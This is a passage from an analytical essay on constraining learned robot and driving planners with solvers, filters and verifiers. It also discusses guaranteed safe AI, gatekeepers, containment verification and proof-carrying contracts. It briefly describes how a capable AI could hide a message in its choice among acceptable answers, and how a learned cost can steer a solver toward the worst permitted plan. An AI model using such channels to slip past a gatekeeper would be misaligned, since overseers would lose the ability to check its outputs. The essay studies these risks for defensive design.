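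After the first two seconds of a trajectory, a collision only lowers its score, so avoiding collisions is a soft constraint. For a stationary obstacle, the collision part of the score never falls below half its maximum. The planner can therefore select a trajectory that hits a parked car in the third second, which the verifier must then reject later.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a stage that both checks and adjusts the learned trajectory. On 220 simulated routes, the learned planner VAD had 117 collisions on its own and 97 with the added stage. Collisions per kilometre fell by a larger proportion, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the car also drove about a fifth farther. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the test for overlapping outlines raised collisions from 10 to 17 with almost no change in distance. Removing the term that rewards progress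 cut collisions to 2, but the car then completed 15 routes instead of 22. Collision counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven, because a planner can always lower its count by driving less.

### Projecting an action onto an allowed set

A projection corrects an unsafe action instead of rejecting it. If a network proposes action π(x) in state x, and K(x) is the set of allowed actions, the robot carries out

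u* = argmin ‖u − π(x)‖² over u ∈ K(x).

A projection step replaces the proposed action with the closest allowed action, so a proposal that is already allowed stays unchanged. HardNet, developed by Min and Azizan, builds this step into the network as its last layer, and its HardNet-CVX version handles any convex set of allowed actions. The layer is differentiable, so training can take the correction into account.

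A projection onto K(x) is a solver with a learned cost. The cost is the squared distance from the network's proposal, and K(x) does not depend on the network. The one-line proof therefore still applies, under the same premises. Avoiding a collision only at the next step is again not enough, so Yun and colleagues' PS2-RL builds K(x) from the simulated backup policy described earlier.

The nearest allowed action may be a poor one. Suppose a robot enters a bend and the network proposes a forward acceleration of 4 and a sideways acceleration of 4, in units where the wheels grip only if the two add up to at most 4. The projection weighs errors in both equally and returns 2 and 2. At its current speed, the robot then turns half as sharply as planned and drifts off its route. A solver whose learned cost weighs errors in sideways acceleration nine times as heavily as errors in forward acceleration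 would return 0.4 forward and 3.6 sideways. This action is also safe, and the robot would gain less speed but keep most of the turn.

A network trained with the projection in place can learn to propose 0.4 and 3.6 itself. Yun and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network followed by their layer can still come arbitrarily close to any continuous policy that stays within the allowed set. In their tests, the quadrotor never crossed the height limit, whether the layer was added during or after training, but training with the layer reduced tracking errors by 41% to 45%. This comparison used only the best of their ten networks.

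### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter extends the projection over several steps. In simplified form, the filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues solves

minimize ‖u(0) − π(x)‖²,
subject to the model and constraints at every step, with x(N) in a terminal set.

The filter solves an ordinary MPC problem with a different objective, which is to find a complete safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the network's. If the terminal set is control-invariant, the filter has the same recursive feasibility as MPC. It also has the same requirements, including a model with a known error bound and a solver that finishes on time.

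Engineers often design the network and filter separately, which can cause chattering, where the network repeatedly proposes crossing a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks it. Suppose a robot must not pass position 8, but its network always proposes one step forward. A check that answers each unsafe proposal with a step back would move the robot back and forth between 8 and 7, while a projection would hold it at 8. The method that switches to a backup policy kept 97.8% of lane episodes safe, and Yun and colleagues suspect that this type of chattering caused its rare violations.

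The full version of the filter compares several future actions with what the network would probably output, so it can start correcting before the robot reaches the limit. Training the network together with the filter also helps. On a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, a network trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately than one trained without it, which followed its path poorly once the filter was on.

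### What a network learns behind a filter

Training with a filter can be difficult because different unsafe proposals can earn the same reward. If the limit is 8, the filter turns proposals of 9 and 20 into the same action, so the network gets no signal that 9 was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

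The effect of aliasing depends on how training treats the filter. If the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, it has to learn from experience that the aliased proposals are equivalent. If it differentiates through the filter, the gradient towards or away from the limit is exactly zero. As shown earlier, a learned cost has the same problem when the solver's plan is at a limit. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when training differentiated through the filter. With a suitable correction, however, differentiating through the filter could match or outperform treating it as part of the environment.

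The usual correction is to penalize the distance between the proposed action and the action the filter returns. A proposal of 20 receives a larger penalty than a proposal of 9, so the network learns to move back towards the limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalizing the squared distance. They caution that even a network trained this way may still propose unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay on.

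Without such a penalty, training does little to teach a network the limits. When Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer from a trained quadrotor policy, the quadrotor crossed the height limit in all 1,000 test episodes, by about half a metre on average. Its tracking also got worse, because the policy had learned to aim for points that the layer would correct. Turning off a filter to save computing time may therefore make a robot less safe than one trained without a filter. A network that outputs cost weights does not carry this risk, because it cannot move the robot without its solver.

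### Filters compared with a learned cost

The table compares the designs when the network is as bad as possible. All the guarantees also require that the constraints match the real world.

| Design | What holds for any network output | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purely learned planner | Only the physical limits of the motors | Nothing further |
| Reject and fall back | The robot follows a plan that passed the check, or the fallback | A fallback that is safe whenever the check fails |
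| Projection | Every action is in the allowed set | A set that never becomes empty and that the solver can search reliably |
| Predictive safety filter | Every action begins a plan that satisfies the constraints | A model with bounded error, a terminal set and a solve at every step |
| Learned cost under MPC | Every action begins a plan that satisfies the constraints | A model with bounded error, a terminal set and a solve at every step |

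The last two designs give the same guarantee, so the choice between them depends on performance and convenience. A filter works with any planner, including one whose choices would be hard to express as a cost, and engineers can replace the planner without redesigning the filter. With a learned cost, the solver can compare all permitted plans by that cost, which helps most when the plan with the lowest cost is not permitted. The experiments above compare filters against penalties and against other filters, so they do not show how large this advantage is.

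A filter does not necessarily save computation either. *Swarm-Gen* (Idoko, Teja and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to generate joint trajectories for a group of drones, then projects them onto the collision-free set. The projection takes most of the computing time because it must consider all the drones together. With 20 drones, there are 190 pairs to keep apart at every time step. The collision constraints are also nonconvex, so the projection may fail to find an allowed trajectory even when one exists. *Swarm-Gen* trains a second network to give the solver a better initial guess.

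On a grid, the PIBT collision shield has neither problem, because it moves one robot at a time and every robot can wait.

### The dispute between Waymo and Tesla

Self-driving companies disagree about whether a purely learned planner is enough. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a large trained model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argued that systems going directly from pixels to steering risk failures that nobody can explain, and called the validation layer "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale, but he gave no figures to support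 this. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favor Waymo because of its long head start in testing.

Waymo calls the validation layer a "hard backstop" that checks trajectories against physical constraints and traffic laws. It also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. These descriptions are compatible only if the final test is a fixed calculation. A formula that compares the car's outline with those of detected objects will catch every planned overlap, whereas a trained validator will miss some, and engineers can only measure how many. Waymo does not say in either post which parts of the check are learned, how often it misses a violation, or what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory.

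The layer may also be less independent than its name suggests. According to the December post, the same part of the model generates both the trajectories and the signals used to validate them. If that part misses an object, the planner and the validator could make the same mistake.

Waymo's evidence for safety is therefore statistical. The company reports that over more than 100 million miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is strong evidence about the system as a whole, far stronger than any simulation in this field provides. But it does not show how much the validation layer contributes, or that every trajectory the car follows satisfies a stated list of constraints.

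Tesla uses a single network that receives camera video and outputs steering and acceleration. In his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who heads the company's AI team, gives the example of a puddle in the road. A rule to avoid puddles conflicts with a rule to stay out of the oncoming lane, and which one should give way depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the driver can see. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him calling such choices "mini-trolley problems" and saying that networks learn human values from human driving.

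This is a good reason to learn the cost, but not to remove the solver. A planner could learn how bad it is to splash through a puddle or cross the centre line and still have a hard constraint against overlapping another car. The example does show that the list of hard constraints should be short, because a ban on entering the oncoming lane would sometimes be wrong.

Elluswamy's other objection, that separate perception and planning modules lose information between them, is harder to answer. In one of his examples, the car has to judge from small leg movements whether birds are about to cross the road. A solver receives only positions and predictions, so it cannot use such details unless another network has already turned them into a prediction or a cost. He also points out that a network takes a predictable amount of time to respond. The time an iterative solver takes is often hard to predict,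 as the 5.74-second solve in the trucking tests showed.

Tesla's safety figures do not settle the question. Elluswamy says that cars using its self-driving software go at least twice as far between collisions as cars driven manually. But in customers' cars a human driver supervises the software and can take over, so the figure reflects the software and the driver together. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin began carrying passengers without a safety monitor in January 2026. Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part, because rare situations matter most. Tesla tests new versions partly in a simulator that is a trained network, so the results depend on how well that network predicts the world.

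Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo, like Tesla, trains its driving model end to end, although it divides the model into parts that engineers can test separately. Wayve, another company known for end-to-end driving, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in a diagram of its design, but the article reports finding no details of how it works.

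NVIDIA keeps more classical software. Its system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model alongside a classical safety stack, with redundant sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA calls the classical part of its driving platform a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". Separate perception could catch an object that the end-to-end model misses, while a validator that relies on the same model might miss it too. Certification generally concerns how engineers developed and tested the software, and does not prove that its plans avoid collisions. It also gives little evidence of how the car behaves when the end-to-end model can overrule the classical stack.

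## What a learned cost can still do within the constraints

Suppose all five premises hold, so the robot never breaks a written constraint. Let H(x) be the total harm that plan x does, including harm that no constraint mentions. The one-line proof then gives only

H(x*) ≤ max H(x) over x ∈ F.

Without knowing something about the network, we can guarantee only that the plan is in F. For any plan y in F, a cost equal to the distance from y is lowest at y, so a network that could output any cost could make an exact solver return any plan in F, including the worst one. If a warehouse's only constraints are the rules against vertex collisions and swaps, F includes plans in which every robot waits forever and plans in which the fleet parks in front of a fire exit.

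### Plans at the edge of what is allowed

Suppose a robot has to pass a person in a corridor and must stay at least 0.5 m away. Passing at a distance of d metres adds d seconds of detour, and the cost includes a discomfort term b/d, where b is the network's output. The total, d + b/d, is lowest at d = √b, so the robot passes at 1 m when b = 1. If b is 0.25 or less, the robot passes at exactly 0.5 m because of the limit.

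The engineer may have chosen 0.5 m to rule out contact, expecting the robot to come that close only rarely. But when b is low, the robot passes everyone at that distance.

A learned cost can also make a car brake harshly without violating any constraint. In the earlier example, a car whose cost rewards speed brakes at its limit of 5 m/s² every time it stops. It never hits the vehicle in front, but the constraints don't cover its passengers, who are thrown forward, or a driver behind, who may not react in time.

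### One robot that is never served

Two queues of robots share a narrow doorway. One robot can pass through per step, but each change of direction leaves the doorway empty for four steps. The queue on the left is always full, and a single robot waits on the right.

If only robots from the left use the doorway, 100 robots get through in 100 steps. Letting through the one robot waiting on the right takes two changes of direction, which waste eight steps and lower the total to 92. A solver that maximizes the number of crossings will never let that robot through. The plan breaks no constraint, because waiting is always allowed.

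A hard limit on waiting time would fix this. With a limit of 200 steps and a steady trickle of robots on the right, the doorway would lose at most eight crossings in every 200 steps, or 4%. But if too many robots reach the limit at once, no plan can serve them all in time, and the solver reports failure. PRIMAL3's waiting counts avoid this problem because they only change priorities, but they don't guarantee a maximum wait.

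The same thing can happen in the heating systems Dogan and colleagues had in mind. If the learned cost gives one occupant's comfort no weight, that person's room may stay at the lowest permitted temperature all winter.

### Harms missing from the list

*Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Jordana and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation in which a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee quickly past an obstacle. A constraint against hitting the obstacle allows swerves that would spill the coffee, so the simulation also limits each joint's acceleration.

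These limits substitute for a rule about the coffee itself. The published problem doesn't constrain the tilt of the cup, and its cost depends only on the position of the arm's end, so the arm could slowly turn the cup upside down without breaking any rule. The obstacle constraint also applies only to the end of the arm, so the elbow could pass through the obstacle. Both gaps are easy to close once someone notices them.

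### Why a better solver can make a wrong cost worse

Suppose a delivery robot drives through a hospital at night. Faster deliveries are useful, but the noise wakes patients. The true value of a trip at speed v is 10v − 4v², and the hard speed limit is 3 m/s. Within that limit, the solver maximizes 10v − nv², where the network supplies n. The best n is 4. The solver returns the smaller of 5/n and 3 m/s.

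| Learned n | Speed chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 m/s | 4 |
| 4 | 1.25 m/s | 6.25 |
| 2.5 | 2 m/s | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 m/s | 0 |
| 0 | 3 m/s | −6 |

With n = 0, the objective ignores noise. A weak solver that starts from a standstill and runs out of time at 1 m/s would achieve a true value of 6. A perfect solver continues to 3 m/s, where the true value is −6, the worst of any permitted speed. The learned objective and the true value rise together up to 1.25 m/s, so the network would appear to work well in tests at low speed.

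The model here is exact, unlike in the earlier examples, where the search exploited prediction errors. The problem is a trade-off between speed, which the objective includes, and quiet, which it omits. Every gain in speed adds noise, which the objective doesn't penalize, so the solver keeps increasing speed until it reaches a constraint. If noise were unrelated to speed, better optimization would not systematically make it worse.

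### Ways to limit the damage

Engineers can add constraints, such as lowering the speed limit to 2 m/s, which raises the worst true value from −6 to 0. The worst case is then a robot that doesn't move at all, which a network could cause with a huge n. A minimum speed would rule that out, but the robot has to be able to stop for people. Each new constraint also makes it more likely that the solver has no permitted plan.

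They can also bound the network's output. If n must stay between 2.5 and 10, the robot drives at 0.5 to 2 m/s, and the true value is at least 4. These bounds don't shrink the feasible set, so they can't leave the solver without a plan. But they work only for terms in the cost, so if nobody included noise, there is no n to bound. The bounds also have to cover all the weights together. If the network could raise the weight on speed from 10 to 20, n = 2.5 would again send the robot to 3 m/s.

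A third option is to use a trusted baseline. The solver finds the best plan under a fixed, hand-written objective, then uses the learned cost to choose only among plans that score almost as well on that objective. Suppose the engineers overestimate the noise and write the objective as 10v − 5v², which has its maximum of 5 at 1 m/s. If plans must score within 1 point of that maximum, the robot can drive at about 0.55 to 1.45 m/s, so the true value is at least 4.3 whatever the network outputs. The true optimum of 1.25 m/s is still available. If F isn't empty, the restricted set isn't either, because it contains the baseline plan.

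This takes a second solve, and replanning can undermine it. Suppose a robot replans every second and may arrive up to two seconds later than the baseline plan would. A plan to wait one second and then leave is within the tolerance. After the robot waits and replans, waiting another second is also within the tolerance, so it may never leave. Measuring the delay from the start of the trip prevents this, although an unexpected obstruction could then make the deadline impossible to meet.

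A baseline can also help with harms that nobody listed, if the robot has used the baseline plan many times without trouble. But the learned plan has to move much like the baseline. Matching its duration and score is not enough, because two plans for the coffee arm could match on both while one keeps the cup upright and the other holds it upside down.

### Language models that set the objective

The arm simulation was part of a broader design in which a language model turns a person's command into a cost function, and MPC minimizes that cost subject to constraints that engineers wrote in advance. Wang and colleagues say this design keeps the robot within the constraints even if the language model hallucinates or someone attacks it.

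The terminal condition requires every plan to end in a state x where V(x) ≥ 0. V(x) is the smallest clearance the robot would ever have if it moved from x as safely as possible. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set within the obstacle constraints, so the condition is as permissive as it can be without letting a plan end in a state from which the robot can't avoid a collision.

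This was tested on a simulated car that had two seconds to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the share of successful runs with and without the terminal condition.

| Steps planned ahead | With terminal condition | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 20 | 100% | 90% |
| 40 | 99% | 98% |

The team computed V for the car on a grid of 3.75 million points. A grid for the arm's 12 state variables would be far too large, so they trained a network to estimate V. The arm succeeded in 11 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 without the condition. But the network's estimate partly determines which plans are permitted, so the first premise no longer holds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet give a formal guarantee.

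Neither test included a language model. Both used a hand-written cost, the distance to the goal. The results support the terminal condition but don't show what behavior a language model's cost would lead to within the constraints.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses a vision-language model to draw a path for a real wheeled robot from a picture of the scene and a text prompt. A trained controller follows the path, and verification software calculates a region that should contain every position the robot can reach as it drives. In one task, the robot had to drive over a food item and treat the other objects as obstacles. The calculation can show that the robot stays near its path, but it can't determine which objects the robot may drive over.

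If the language model also writes the constraints, the guarantee depends on its translation, because a solver enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on planning problems, both as planners and as translators into a formal language that a solver can use. Adding a single sentence with a constraint consistently halved performance. Newer models may well do better.

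In *SLoSa* (2026), a small language model proposes a robot's sequence of actions, and a separate verifier checks the complete sequence against constraints written in PDDL3, a formal planning language. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) explains that some such check is needed because language models do not inherently test each step of a plan against formal rules, whereas classical planners enforce constraints as they search.

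The planner in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps a list of written safety rules that grows as people identify new hazards. A hazard should therefore cause trouble only until someone adds a rule for it. A second model inspects each plan, and the robot asks a person for help after three failed inspections. But because this inspector is also a trained model, it may pass a plan that breaks a listed rule, so the second premise doesn't hold.

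### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar division of labor for powerful AI systems in general, called guaranteed safe AI. As Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarizes it, the AI system's outputs are checked using three components before they can affect the world. A world model describes what an output would cause, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the output meets the specification according to the model. The proposal also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a trusted backup if the world stops matching the model.

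| Guaranteed safe AI | Counterpart in a planner | Premise it has to support |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted AI system | Network that sets the cost | The network can't change the rules (1) |
| Verifier | Solver, or a final check of its plan | Every accepted plan meets the rules (2) |
| Backup controller | Terminal condition and braking plan | A permitted action always exists (3) |
| Safety specification | Hard constraints | Permitted plans are safe in the world (4) |
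| World model | Motion model and predicted obstacles | Permitted plans are safe, and the machine follows them (4, 5) |

The main difference is that the AI usually proposes a complete solution instead of ranking options for a solver. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, describes an AI that must supply a solution and a proof that it meets the specification. A simple program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails. This is the same arrangement as rejecting a trajectory and falling back, except that the AI has the hard task of finding the proof.

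Like the one-line proof, this argument doesn't depend on the network's internals. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the weights of even a small language model are far too complex to verify. Ammann largely agrees but replies that the proposal doesn't try to verify them.

### Can anyone write down what counts as harm?

Ammann argues that a formal specification doesn't have to capture everything people want, in response to critics who say that none will capture what people mean by safety. It can name states that the system must not enter, as a collision constraint does. Outsiders can also inspect an explicit specification and object to it. She concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

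Machines that synthesize DNA have become the standard test case, because AI could help someone design a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in biology. Ammann suggests testing only whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. This would block some useful gene therapies, which she considers acceptable. The test would miss toxin genes, which can do harm without a virus, so someone would have to add them to the specification.

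Omohundro would avoid the biological question by having a safety board approve a list of permitted sequences and letting the machine make nothing else. The machine would then block a hazard that nobody has thought of, unless the board had approved it by mistake, whereas a list of forbidden sequences would let it through. But the machine would also block every harmless sequence that the board hasn't reviewed. A robot could similarly be limited to a set of tested routes, but it would lose much of the flexibility that makes planning useful.

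### Can anyone model people and society?

The world model faces the same difficulty as a robot's predictions of pedestrians, on a much larger scale. Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without specifying the temperature. The reachable sets described earlier work this way, but a cautious enough model of a pedestrian leaves the car no way past. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the post, calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both correct and useful.

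Ammann accepts that the approach is less suitable when the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their behavior averages out. She considers electrical grids and supply chains better candidates. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but general AI when they argue that it is important. This seems to me the most telling criticism, because Ammann's concession excludes chatbots, one of the most common ways people use AI.

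Learned world models would extend this approach to more domains but weaken the guarantee. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that accurate prediction does not establish safety. A model trained to predict rewards can represent two situations identically even when they differ in the detail that determines which action is safe.

A capable AI might also hide a harmful message in its choice among acceptable answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI can only give it or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Where that is too strict, one can instead limit the number of acceptable answers. A choice among 1,024 equally acceptable plans can convey 10 bits. Requiring a unique answer would defeat the purpose of a learned cost, which is to choose among many permitted plans.

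### What does a proof about a model establish?

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection in his talk is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Even with a perfect verifier, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort listing specific threats and working out how each might occur. Another critic whom Ammann quotes points out that the proof for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its software, not the landing.

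Her reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least states them where people can check them. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. I don't think this follows, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring can detect some of the cases where it isn't.

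According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an accepted proof guarantees safety only if the verifier accepts no invalid proofs and the mathematical definition of "safe" matches what people mean by the word. Otherwise, the system can be dangerous even if the theorem is true.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behavior above a certain level of complexity, a limit that better engineering can't remove. This makes a gatekeeper that blocks everything unproved less useful but not less safe, because it will sometimes reject a safe plan. The backup therefore has to be good enough to use.

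### What the work of 2025 and 2026 has delivered

The largest test of the proposal is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple designed it, and Ammann now directs it. Its original aim was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

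The plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a project to train specialized AI for the work because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. It moved the project's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round continues. In one first-round project, a team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with companies to test them.

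The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She also expects that people will have to put more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Critics of the proposal had similarly accepted that AI would help with proofs but predicted that modelling and specification would remain the hard part.

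Her thesis also proposes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This baseline is like the hospital robot's, and it avoids having to define an acceptable world from scratch. It works well only where doing nothing is acceptable. A power-grid controller that does nothing during a fault could cause a blackout, and a specification that only compares it with inaction would permit that.

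Software suits the argument better because a program can control every channel through which an AI agent acts. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies the argument almost exactly as in the one-line proof. The software around the agent has a fixed policy on what may pass, and a machine-checked proof shows that the policy holds whatever actions the agent requests. The guarantee requires trust in the policy, the proof software, and the assumption that every real effect goes through the checked interface, but not in the model, its training or its prompts.

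*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires an agent to prove that an operation respects an agreed contract before the operation runs. The formal description has to include every relevant change that could occur between the proof and the operation, including changes made by others. If two agents can each spend from an account that must keep a balance of £500, a proof based on the balance a moment ago may already be out of date.

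The contents of the contract matter as much as the proof. If the contract limits each payment to £100, no output from the model can cause a larger payment, but the contract still permits a thousand payments of £100 to a fraudster. A cap on total payments would limit the loss, and a list of approved payees would block the fraudster unless someone had approved them.
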